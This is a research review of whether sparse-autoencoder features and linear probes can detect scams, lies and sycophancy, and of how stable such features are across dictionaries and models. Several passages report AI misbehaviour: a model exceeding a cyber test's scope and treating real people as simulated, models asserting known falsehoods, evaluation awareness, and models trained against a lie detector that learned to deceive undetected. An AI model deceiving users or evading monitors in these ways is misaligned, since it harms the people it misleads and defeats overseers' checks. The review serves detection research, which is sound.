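Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a simulated recreation of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. If a model treats real people as part of an exercise, its deception features might activate as little as they do in a game.

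A better control would help to decide between these explanations. Researchers could run the same game with the model as an honest Liberal and give it the same speech, "I am a Liberal", in both roles, so that only the truth and purpose of the words would differ. If one unlabelled feature separated the two versions across many different games, the problem would be the labels. If only a combination of many features did, the computation would be spread across those features. DeLeeuw and colleagues report no such comparison.

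Their findings are compatible with Anthropic's because the two teams measured different things. Suppose a model deceives someone in 40 of 1,000 transcripts, and a feature flags 10 transcripts, 8 of them deceptive. Researchers who check the flagged transcripts will find that 80% are deceptive, while those who check the deceptive transcripts will find that the feature missed 32 of the 40. Anthropic's published episodes are all ones that its methods found, so they don't show how much the features missed.

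### Later system cards

Anthropic continued to examine its models' internals in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. It lists this analysis under the reliability of its alignment assessment, alongside tests for deliberate underperformance.

The same card describes behaviour that would be useful for testing manipulation features. Mythos 5.1 followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false more often than other recent Claude models did, when it judged them to be fairly harmless. Comparing features between replies that assert the falsehood and replies that decline would test the question more directly than a party game does. A version without safeguards also scored within the range for Anthropic's second tier of harmful manipulation on a test of running influence campaigns, but Anthropic calls that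 result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

The November 2026 card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are also the same underlying model (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). It scores internal states from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). An investigator reviews each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge assigns the score. A state that is present but unconnected to anything the model does gets at most 5, while a score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the state to a concrete choice.

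43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A manipulation score on the same scale would be more useful than a raw activation, because a model that was only reading about a con artist should score low. But any connection to the model's choices is still the judge's interpretation. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour.

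Evaluation awareness matters for manipulation too, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Anthropic computed three vectors related to evaluation awareness from contrasting prompts and suppressed them in an early version of Mythos Preview. The model then cooperated more with human misuse, but its deception scores rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

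## Can these features detect scams and manipulation?

Sparse-autoencoder features can help detect spam, lies and flattery, but a linear probe trained directly on the model's activations usually does as well or better. A single labelled feature often does much worse than a set of features or a probe. The main comparisons test detection of false statements, extravagant praise and harmful requests, not manipulation itself, so their results apply only partly to scams.

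### Three ways to build a detector

The simplest detector uses one feature. An engineer finds a feature labelled "scam emails" and picks a threshold, and the detector flags any message on which the feature's activation exceeds it. The engineer needs only enough examples to set the threshold, and if the label is right, anyone can see why a message was flagged.

Another option is to train a classifier on many features. It gives feature $i$ a learned weight $w_i$ and computes

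$$p = \sigma\left(\sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i(\mathbf{x}) + b\right)$$

where $S$ is the chosen set of features and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The engineer can choose $S$ by reading labels, or by keeping the features whose average activation differs most between scams and honest messages.

The last option skips the dictionary and trains a linear probe on the raw activations.

Features are calculated from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, but they could make the information it does contain easier to use. If a dictionary has a good scam feature, a classifier needs only a few examples to find it, whereas a raw probe on Llama 3.1 8B has to learn 4,096 weights and may pick up accidental differences. However, the features lose anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

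Most of the tests below measure AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

### Spam messages

The closest test to a scam filter comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which ran 113 datasets through Google's Gemma-2-9B, including one of spam and ordinary text messages. The best single feature had an AUC of 0.907 on that dataset, while every classifier the team trained on many features or on raw activations reached at least 0.995. Given one spam and one ordinary message, the single feature ranks them in the wrong order about one time in 11. The standard probe on raw activations, with an AUC of 0.999, does so about one time in 1,000.

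The best-performing feature is labelled "keywords and phrases related to text messaging and SMS communications", which describes texting rather than spam or fraud. Perhaps it works because spam texts often tell people to text a number. A fraudster who asks for a bank transfer wouldn't need to mention texting, so the feature might do badly on the messages that matter most.

Other datasets show the same pattern. The best feature for detecting fake news, with an AUC of 0.968, has a label about conspiracy theories and secretive organisations. The best one for telling AI text from human text fires mainly on punctuation, which works because the AI texts in that dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. All of these features are good detectors on the datasets used to select them, but it is easy to imagine data on which they would fail.

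A feature can also have a correct label and still be an unreliable detector. One feature, labeled as responding to living rooms, identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. A scam feature with the same gap would miss fraud written in French.

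### Lies

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) compared a detector made of deception features with a raw probe. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples in which a model receives facts and a question, and gives either a truthful or a deceptive reply. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive reply is that nothing has. They count a reply as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the supplied facts.

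The feature-based detector used 1,598 features from a public dictionary, chosen because their labels contained words such as "lie" and "deceit". A classifier trained on each feature's maximum, minimum and mean over the reply reached an AUC of 0.903. A linear probe on raw activations from the middle of Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.993 with the same 3,250 training examples. The probe also did clearly better with only 300 examples, even though a ready-made set of deception features should help when training data is scarce.

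This comparison puts the dictionary at a slight disadvantage, because the classifier could use only features found by keyword search. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that features chosen this way were mostly inactive while models lied in their party game. A classifier that could pick from the whole dictionary might find better features that the search missed because of their labels. Still, the test shows that 1,598 features with "deception" labels together carry less usable information about these lies than the activation at one token.

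Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, removed this problem by giving the same types of probe either raw activations or the full set of 131,072 features from one layer of Gemma-2-27B. They trained on 1,000 DolusChat examples and tested on four quite different kinds of lie. These are the AUCs for ordinary logistic regression:

| Kind of lie | Raw activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
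| Convincing a user of something false about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Giving wrong answers to questions in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Sparse features show no clear advantage in the two harmful settings. Moustafa and colleagues call these the main exception to their finding of no gain, but this rests on a few individual scores. Across the other types of probe, the largest improvement in AUC in those settings was 0.01, and the average AUC was equal in one setting and lower in the other. One probe's recall rose from 20% to 36%, but recall at a fixed threshold can rise just because a probe flags more replies of every kind.

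The low scores in both columns matter more than the differences between them. An AUC of 0.35 means the probe usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Some of the information was present, because probes trained on part of each test set, and read after a follow-up question about deception, scored between 0.61 and 0.92. The low-scoring probes failed to transfer from one kind of lie to another. A manipulation detector trained on fake bank emails could fail in the same way on romance fraud, whichever representation it used.

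### Flattery

The most favourable result for sparse features comes from a sycophancy detector. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) started with a neutral reply from Llama 3.1 8B. They had the model rewrite it in three increasingly sycophantic steps and in three steps towards rejecting the user, which gave seven levels. They kept only the features whose average activation never fell at any step from neutral to one of the extremes, reasoning that a feature linked to sycophancy by accident is unlikely to rise steadily with it.

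A classifier on these features then sorted replies into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting. The main test set came from questions that Anthropic had written to invite sycophancy, and the other three came from new scenarios. This table gives the accuracy of the strongest version and two of its baselines:

| Test set | Filtered features | All features | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
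| Anthropic's questions | 98.3% | 98.3% | 54.8% |
| Policy outside the United States | 100.0% | 90.0% | 64.0% |
| Office scenarios | 98.3% | 96.7% | 63.9% |
| Culture | 98.3% | 90.0% | 86.8% |

The filter seems to help the detector handle new subjects. However, judging from the percentages, each new set appears to contain only 60 replies, so the gap between 90.0% and 98.3% would be five replies.

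The comparison with Gemini overstates how well the trained classifier did, because the classifier had learned what the researchers meant by "neutral". Llama's neutral replies were rather sycophantic, and Gemini gave them an average score of about 6 on a scale from −10 to 10. A judge that classified every extreme reply correctly but called every neutral one sycophantic would score 67%, close to several of Gemini's results.

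The table doesn't include a probe on raw activations. Bohacek and colleagues call one of their baselines "linear probing", but it uses unfiltered dictionary features. They report a raw probe only in an appendix, where it reaches 95.2% at the same layer in a different set-up. That is close enough to leave open whether the filtered features do better than a raw probe, and there are no raw-probe results for the three new subjects, where the filter helped most.

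The sycophancy detector also tracks overt flattery much more closely than agreement with the user, so it could miss a model that calmly agrees with a false claim. When Bohacek and colleagues had a language model rate each reply for seven qualities, the features' total activation had a correlation of 0.75 with overt flattery, but only about 0.03 with either going along with the user's beliefs or failing to correct mistakes. Failure to correct mistakes hardly varied between replies, so there was little for the features to track. These results fit the evidence that praise and false agreement have separate directions.

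The most sycophantic replies are absurd, and one addresses its reader as "Dearest Supreme Being". The features that respond to such text have labels like "God's omnipresence and timeless nature" and "Quality signifier tokens in image generation prompts". A keyword search for "flattery" would have missed these features, and Bohacek and colleagues had to write new labels for them.

### Why some studies favour sparse features

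Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report more positive results in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used Gemma 2 models to detect toxic language, harmful prompts and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. Their classifiers trained on sparse features often beat both a word-count method and a probe on raw activations.

The two kinds of classifier used different tokens, however. Gallifant and colleagues added up each feature over the whole text, then recorded whether the total exceeded 1. Their raw probe used only the last token. If a scam message asks for gift cards in the middle and ends with "Kind regards", the summed features include any that fired on "gift cards", while the raw probe depends on what information the model has carried forward to the last token.

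Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether this accounts for the advantage. When both methods used only the last token, sparse features outperformed the raw probe on 2.2% of datasets. When the features came from every token but the raw probe still used only the last, that share rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the researchers let the raw probe use all the tokens too, weighted by relevance, so more than half of the apparent advantage disappeared. Turning feature strengths into on-or-off values, as Gallifant and colleagues had done, made the results worse in these tests.

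Their broader experiment tested whether an engineer who already picks the best of five standard methods, judged on held-back data, would get a better detector by adding sparse features to the options. On average, the addition didn't help, whether training data were plentiful, scarce, unbalanced between the two classes or partly mislabelled. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that early gains kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline, and add that "we really wanted SAEs to win!"

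In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar experience with detectors for harmful requests. They trained the detectors on Gemma 2 9B with some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as requests to repeat it in capital letters. A scam detector also needs to recognize when a request containing harmful text is harmless, since people may paste a suspicious email into a chatbot to ask whether it's genuine.

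The raw probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 features together did well on familiar jailbreaks but clearly worse on new ones. The team had hoped for the opposite, since they expected sparse features to be better at ignoring accidental cues.

One possible cause is that the public dictionary was trained on ordinary documents, not conversations. The team trained it further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. A raw probe also did significantly worse when they gave it the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the dictionary loses some of the information that distinguishes a harmful request.

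Sparse features may still outperform raw activations on some tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues found individual datasets where they did, but the published tests can't predict whether the same would be true for fraud. A claim that sparse features are better means little unless both methods use the same tokens, are trained on the same examples and are tested on data unlike their training data.

### How often a feature misses its own concept

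Examining only the texts that activate a feature doesn't show which texts it should have fired on but didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured these misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 snippets that activate it and had a language model write 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new snippets on which it fires.

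The researchers didn't show the language model the feature's label, because a vague label would lead it to write unsuitable texts and make a good feature look bad. To check that the new texts were fair tests, they mixed 62 that had failed to activate their feature with real examples. People who didn't know which were which rated 79% of those 62 indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

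Most features in a dictionary of about 1 million for Gemma 2 2B fired reliably on texts that matched their concept. But among 1,347 features that scored highly for interpretability, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the matching texts, and 23 (1.7%) on no more than a fifth. Someone who read only the top examples for one of those 23 would see a clear concept but wouldn't know that the feature misses most cases of it. On average, features in larger dictionaries also fired on a smaller share of matching texts.

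A scam feature might do worse than these figures suggest. The study only included features that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and kept firing when the researchers cut the text to a short snippet. These filters removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries, and Tian and colleagues note that they may favour simple features. Scam emails are uncommon in ordinary text and hard to recognise from 20 words. The measure also counts any activation above zero as a success, whereas a real alarm would need a higher threshold and so would miss more scams.

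High sensitivity in this sense doesn't guarantee broad coverage either, because the new texts are modeled on the old ones. The "living room" feature could score perfectly on English snippets and still fail on French text.

One known cause of misses is feature absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire because a more specific one fires instead. For example, a fraud feature might not fire on fake invoices if the dictionary had a separate feature for them. Combining several features could reduce this problem, which is one reason classifiers that use many features do much better than single features.

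### Most alarms would be false

Even a detector with an excellent AUC can produce mostly false alarms if scams are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of messages that are scams, $t$ the share of scams the detector catches, and $f$ the share of honest messages it wrongly flags. The probability that an alarm is true is

$$P(\text{scam} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

For realistic error rates, we can borrow those of Cundy and Gleave's raw-activation lie detector, the one with an AUC of 0.993. It caught about 91% of lies when its threshold let it wrongly flag 1% of truthful replies, and about 68% when the limit was 0.1%. Suppose a scam detector had the same rates, and that one message in 1,000 is a scam. Out of a million messages:

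| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Scams caught, out of 1,000 | 910 | 680 |
| Honest messages flagged, out of 999,000 | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 8.3% | 40.5% |

At the lower threshold, 11 out of 12 alarms are false. At the higher threshold, a much smaller share of alarms are false, but the detector misses almost a third of the scams. To catch 91% of scams with half of its alarms correct, the detector would have to flag only about one honest message in 1,100.

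Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. Blocking 9,990 honest messages to stop 910 scams would annoy a lot of people. If an alarm only triggers a closer look, then only 10,900 of the million messages need one, and they include most of the scams. A second check with the same error rates would leave 828 scams and about 100 honest messages, so 89% of the final alarms would be correct.

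That calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. Most detectors tend to misclassify a genuine notice about an overdue bill as a scam for the same reasons. The second check would help more if it used different information, such as whether the sender's address belongs to the bank.

Testing a detector at such low error rates also takes a lot of honest messages. With only 300, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of them would probably make no mistakes and look perfect. Cundy and Gleave had this problem when setting their thresholds, and estimate that finer distinctions would require thousands of examples.

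### When the detector becomes a target

These error rates also apply only when nobody is trying to avoid the detector. Cundy and Gleave built their detector to study attempts to avoid it. They trained models with a reward of 2 for a lie the detector missed, 1 for a truthful reply and −1 for a lie it caught. This imitates a company whose human raters like pleasant falsehoods unless the detector alerts them to check.

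Models that practised on their own replies ended up deceiving in more than 85% of replies when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, and the detector missed nearly all of those lies. When the detector caught more than 90% of lies, models became mostly honest. Models that learned from a fixed set of example replies, and so couldn't experiment, deceived less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

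In some runs, the researchers also loosened the constraint that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. At one very loose setting, the model found a template that the detector missed and used it for every reply. Each reply began by announcing a cautious response, then gave some "initial reports".

These experiments used the raw probe, but dictionary features have no obvious protection against the same process. A flattery detector would be especially vulnerable if a company used it in training, because users often reward praise. The model could learn to please people in ways the detector misses, such as the neutral-sounding false agreement that Bohacek and colleagues' features barely track. Scammers can see which of their messages get a response and send more like those, even though they can't train against a model's activations directly.

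### What dictionaries are still useful for

After their negative results, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority at Google DeepMind. They still expect the method to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour in models. For routine monitoring, they were more impressed by linear probes, which worked well and need little compute.

The dictionary's readable features did help them in one way, by exposing accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. They removed these differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the raw probe too, since it might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts. Kantamneni and colleagues used features to find similar flaws in their datasets. The dictionary is convenient for this but not essential, because they showed they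 could also find the flaws by looking at the words on which an ordinary probe scored highest.

A sensible scam detector might therefore use a probe on the model's raw activations to flag messages and a sparse autoencoder to examine what was flagged. If the features most active on the flagged messages concerned text messaging or banks in general, the engineer would know that the probe's training examples needed to be improved.

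It is risky to feel reassured because no scam or manipulation feature is active. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers have no list of a model's true features to compare with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, so they can't tell directly what the dictionary is missing. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's activation verbalizer picked up apparent awareness of a grader that no known feature picked up, so a monitor built only from the dictionary's labels would have missed it.

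## Are the features the same across dictionaries, training runs and model sizes?

Many features change or disappear when researchers train a larger dictionary or retrain the same one from a different random start. Concepts seem to be more stable than features. For example, models of several sizes distinguish praise from false agreement, although each does so along its own direction. Nobody appears to have tracked a scam or manipulation feature from one model size to another.

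Sonnet's scam email feature belongs to a single dictionary for a 2024 model. An engineer who wants a scam feature in a newer model has to search again, and it would help to know how likely that model is to have one.

### Larger dictionaries split features and add new ones

Templeton and colleagues found a San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, two related features in the middle dictionary and eleven more specific ones in the largest. This is feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Larger dictionaries also cover concepts that smaller ones miss. For example, the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features with no apparent counterpart in the smallest.

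Even the largest dictionary is incomplete. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them.

Whether a concept gets its own feature depends heavily on how common it is. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), estimated how often each name occurs in the training text, and checked whether each dictionary had a feature for it. In all four categories, rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. A concept had an even chance of its own feature at a frequency of roughly

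$$q \approx \frac{1}{N_{\mathrm{alive}}}$$

where $q$ is the number of mentions per token of text and $N_{\mathrm{alive}}$ is the number of features that aren't dead. The measured thresholds were slightly lower than this. For Sonnet's three dictionaries, the formula gives one mention per 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features.

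If romance fraud came up once in 50 million tokens (an invented figure), a dictionary would need about 50 million working features for an even chance of having one for it. That is over four times as many as Sonnet's largest dictionary has. If 65% of the features were dead, as in that dictionary, the new one would need about 143 million in total. The real number would probably be higher, because larger dictionaries had a higher share of dead features (the smallest had only 2%).

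This is only a rough guide, because a text search can count "zinc" or "Lisbon" but may miss a story about a lonely widower and a fake army doctor that never uses the words "romance fraud". Templeton and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the frequency that matters is in the model's training text or the dictionary's, because the two texts were so similar. If it's the dictionary's, researchers could get a romance fraud feature with less compute by training a dictionary on scam reports.

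A model can have a concept without having a dedicated feature for it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could represent by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". Features for online dating, deception and money transfers could represent romance fraud in the same way.

### Why no dictionary size gives a final list

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that researchers probably can't find a model's true features by enlarging the dictionary until features stop splitting. They define canonical units as a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

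One test of a smaller dictionary's completeness was to insert features from a larger dictionary into it. When a new feature improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. When it made the reconstruction worse, the combined dictionary represented something twice, and the new feature could replace an old one.

Cosine similarity predicted fairly well which of these would happen, so they used it to sort the rest. In a dictionary of 1,536 features for the small model GPT-2, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary was only about 0.3.

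Researchers tested whether features can be broken down by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It approximated each direction using about four of 2,304 components. For instance, the direction for Albert Einstein contained components for science, famous people, astronomy and German. The breakdown is partial, because the components explained only 55% of the variation among the directions. But many of the components closely resembled features in smaller dictionaries, which suggests that large dictionaries partly consist of combinations of simpler features.

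The pressure toward sparsity encourages combined features. Suppose scams arrive by email, phone or text message, and claim to come from a bank, a tax office or a lottery. Six features, one for each channel and each claimed sender, can describe every scam, but each scam activates two. With nine combined features, such as "tax scam by phone", each scam activates only one. Once a dictionary has room for nine, training may favor this sparser solution, even though it adds no information and may leave no general feature for phone scams.

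Whether a phishing feature is found in a model can depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A broad feature from a small dictionary might be better for detecting fraud in general, while narrow features from a large dictionary might be better for distinguishing between schemes. Their experiments used two fairly small models and no dictionary close to the size of Sonnet's largest, so it is uncertain how much features combine at that scale.

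Sonnet's phishing feature is on the published list only for the smallest dictionary, and the same comparison could show what happened to it in the largest. Both dictionaries cover the same layer, so Anthropic could compute the cosine similarity between that feature's direction and every direction in the largest dictionary. Several fairly close matches would suggest that the feature had split.

### The same training from a different random start

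A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same model and the same text, in the same order, changing only the seed.

Feature 12 in one dictionary has no connection to feature 12 in another, so the researchers first had to pair the features up. They ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

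Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and two of about 33,000 each for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

Many unmatched features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature fires. So even if a scam feature has an accurate label, a second training run might not find it again.

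Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries for GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature in one of them reappears in the others:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other dictionaries with a feature whose cosine with feature } i \text{ is at least } 0.7}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their labels, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

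Unstable features weren't just noise, however. Together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, but each run divided it up differently. In this invented example, two runs cover the same three dimensions:

| | Urgency | Request for money | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run A, feature 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run A, feature 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Run B, feature 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
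| Run B, feature 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| Run B, feature 3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The best cosine between a feature in run A and one in run B is 2/3, or about 0.67, so none of the six features has a match under the 0.7 rule. A researcher using run A would report a secrecy feature, while one using run B would report a feature for urgent requests for money that don't involve secrecy.

It's hard to guess how stable a real scam feature would be. Scams are rare in ordinary text, and Paulo and Belrose found that rarer features are less likely to recur, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. But scams are defined by meaning rather than spelling, and features for broader meanings tended to be more stable.

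Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, estimate a feature's stability from a single dictionary. They found that features with many close neighbours recurred more than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. Neighbour crowding alone distinguished stable from unstable features with an AUC of 0.816, and six measures together reached 0.869. If a scam feature has close neighbours for spam, extortion and identity theft, that would be weak evidence that it is stable.

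### How much of the instability comes from the training method?

The share of features that recur varies enormously between studies. Most of these dictionaries use TopK, which keeps only the $k$ strongest features on each token in place of the L1 penalty used for Sonnet:

| Study | Dictionary | Test | Features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, TopK | Same partner in encoder and decoder, two runs | 30% |
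| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, TopK | Same partner in encoder and decoder, two runs | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, TopK, $k$ = 64 | Decoder match in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, L1 penalty | Decoder match in at least 95% of other runs | 81% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, TopK, $k$ = 64 | Decoder match in both other runs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, TopK, $k$ = 256 | Decoder match in both other runs | 3% |

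The L1 result is encouraging for the Sonnet features, although the L1 dictionary reconstructed GPT-2's activations less well than the TopK one. But Sonnet's dictionaries are much larger, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. Templeton and colleagues trained only one dictionary of each size, so nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the scam email feature would appear again in a second training run.

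Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reject the pessimistic reading in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They report a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on a language model, and argue that suitable training choices can make features reproducible. However, their score is the average cosine between paired features, not the share of features that recur. If 60% of pairs had a cosine of 0.97 and 40% had 0.55, the average would be 0.80, but 40% of the features would fail the 0.7 test. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how to measure consistency.

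They also found that TopK was more consistent than the standard method on artificial data. Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, found the opposite on real models. The artificial data came from only 16 known features, so the results on real models are a better guide here.

Training on more data makes features more reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features with a strict match rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million, although the smaller runs already reconstructed the activations fairly well. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a particular feature is reproducible. But in the main setting that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, the share of unstable features levelled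 off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

Researchers have also tried to make dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. The drawback is that this method requires extra training runs.

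In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights. Among live features in dictionaries for Pythia 70M, the share that passed a strict matching test rose from under 2% to about 35%. The success rate for steering rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. But at the setting used for steering, only 1,699 of 16,384 features stayed alive. By the frequency rule, a smaller dictionary is less likely to have a feature for anything as rare as romance fraud, so gaining stability this way could mean losing the features that a fraud researcher wants.

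### From a base model to its chat version

In 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested whether a dictionary trained on a base model still works on the version fine-tuned for conversation (*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*). It did for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, except on unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total. It failed for the first version of Google's Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual during fine-tuning. Training the Mistral dictionary on 5 million more tokens fixed the problem with large activations, whereas training a new dictionary took 800 million.

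A dictionary trained on a base model can reconstruct the chat model's activations well even if its features fire in different situations. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found this in six pairs of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The base dictionaries' reconstructions were only about 7% to 9% worse on the chat models. But on the roughly 13% to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations differed most, the features active in both models made up 10% to 50% of those active in either.

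The features linked to refusal can differ between a base model and its chat version. Galichin and colleagues used one dictionary to find the 64 features that harmful requests activated most, relative to harmless ones, in Gemma-2-2B and in its chat version. Only 5 features were on both lists. They then combined each list into a single direction and removed it from the chat model. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features cut the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's features cut it to about 70%.

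A scam feature could drift in the same way. In a base model it might fire on scam emails, and after fine-tuning it might also fire when a user asks for one, just before the model refuses. Its direction and its index in the dictionary would be the same, but a label based on web pages would no longer describe it fully. A feature's effects can change too. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, steering changed sycophancy in chat models but had little effect on it in their base versions. Researchers should test a feature again after fine-tuning, even if the dictionary still fits.

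### Matching features in different models

Within one layer of one model, two features are similar if their directions have a high cosine similarity. This doesn't work across models, because cosine similarity isn't defined between a direction made of 2,000 numbers and one made of 4,000. Even when both directions have the same number of entries, the third number in one model has no particular relation to the third number in the other.

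Researchers can instead compare when the features fire. They run both models on the same messages and record each feature's highest activation on each one. If $a_m$ is the value for a feature in model A on message $m$, and $b_m$ is the value for a feature in model B, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_m (a_m-\bar{a})(b_m-\bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_m (a_m-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_m (b_m-\bar{b})^2}}$$

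where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are averages over the messages. If the first feature scores 0, 0, 3 and 6 on four messages and the second scores 0, 0, 1 and 2, then $r = 1$, even though the second is weaker. Using whole messages also avoids the problem that different models split text into different tokens.

The messages need to include honest requests for money, or a scam feature in one model could correlate strongly with a general money feature in the other.

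Another approach is a crosscoder, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe as a shared dictionary for a base model and its fine-tuned version. In its simplest form, each feature has one strength $f_i$ but a separate direction in each model:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{A} = \mathbf{b}^{A} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}^{A}_i, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{B} = \mathbf{b}^{B} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}^{B}_i$$

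Each feature has a direction in both models, so the features are already matched. If $\mathbf{d}^{B}_i$ is close to zero, feature $i$ seems to matter only in model A. The two directions can have different numbers of dimensions, so the same equations could in principle cover a small and a large model.

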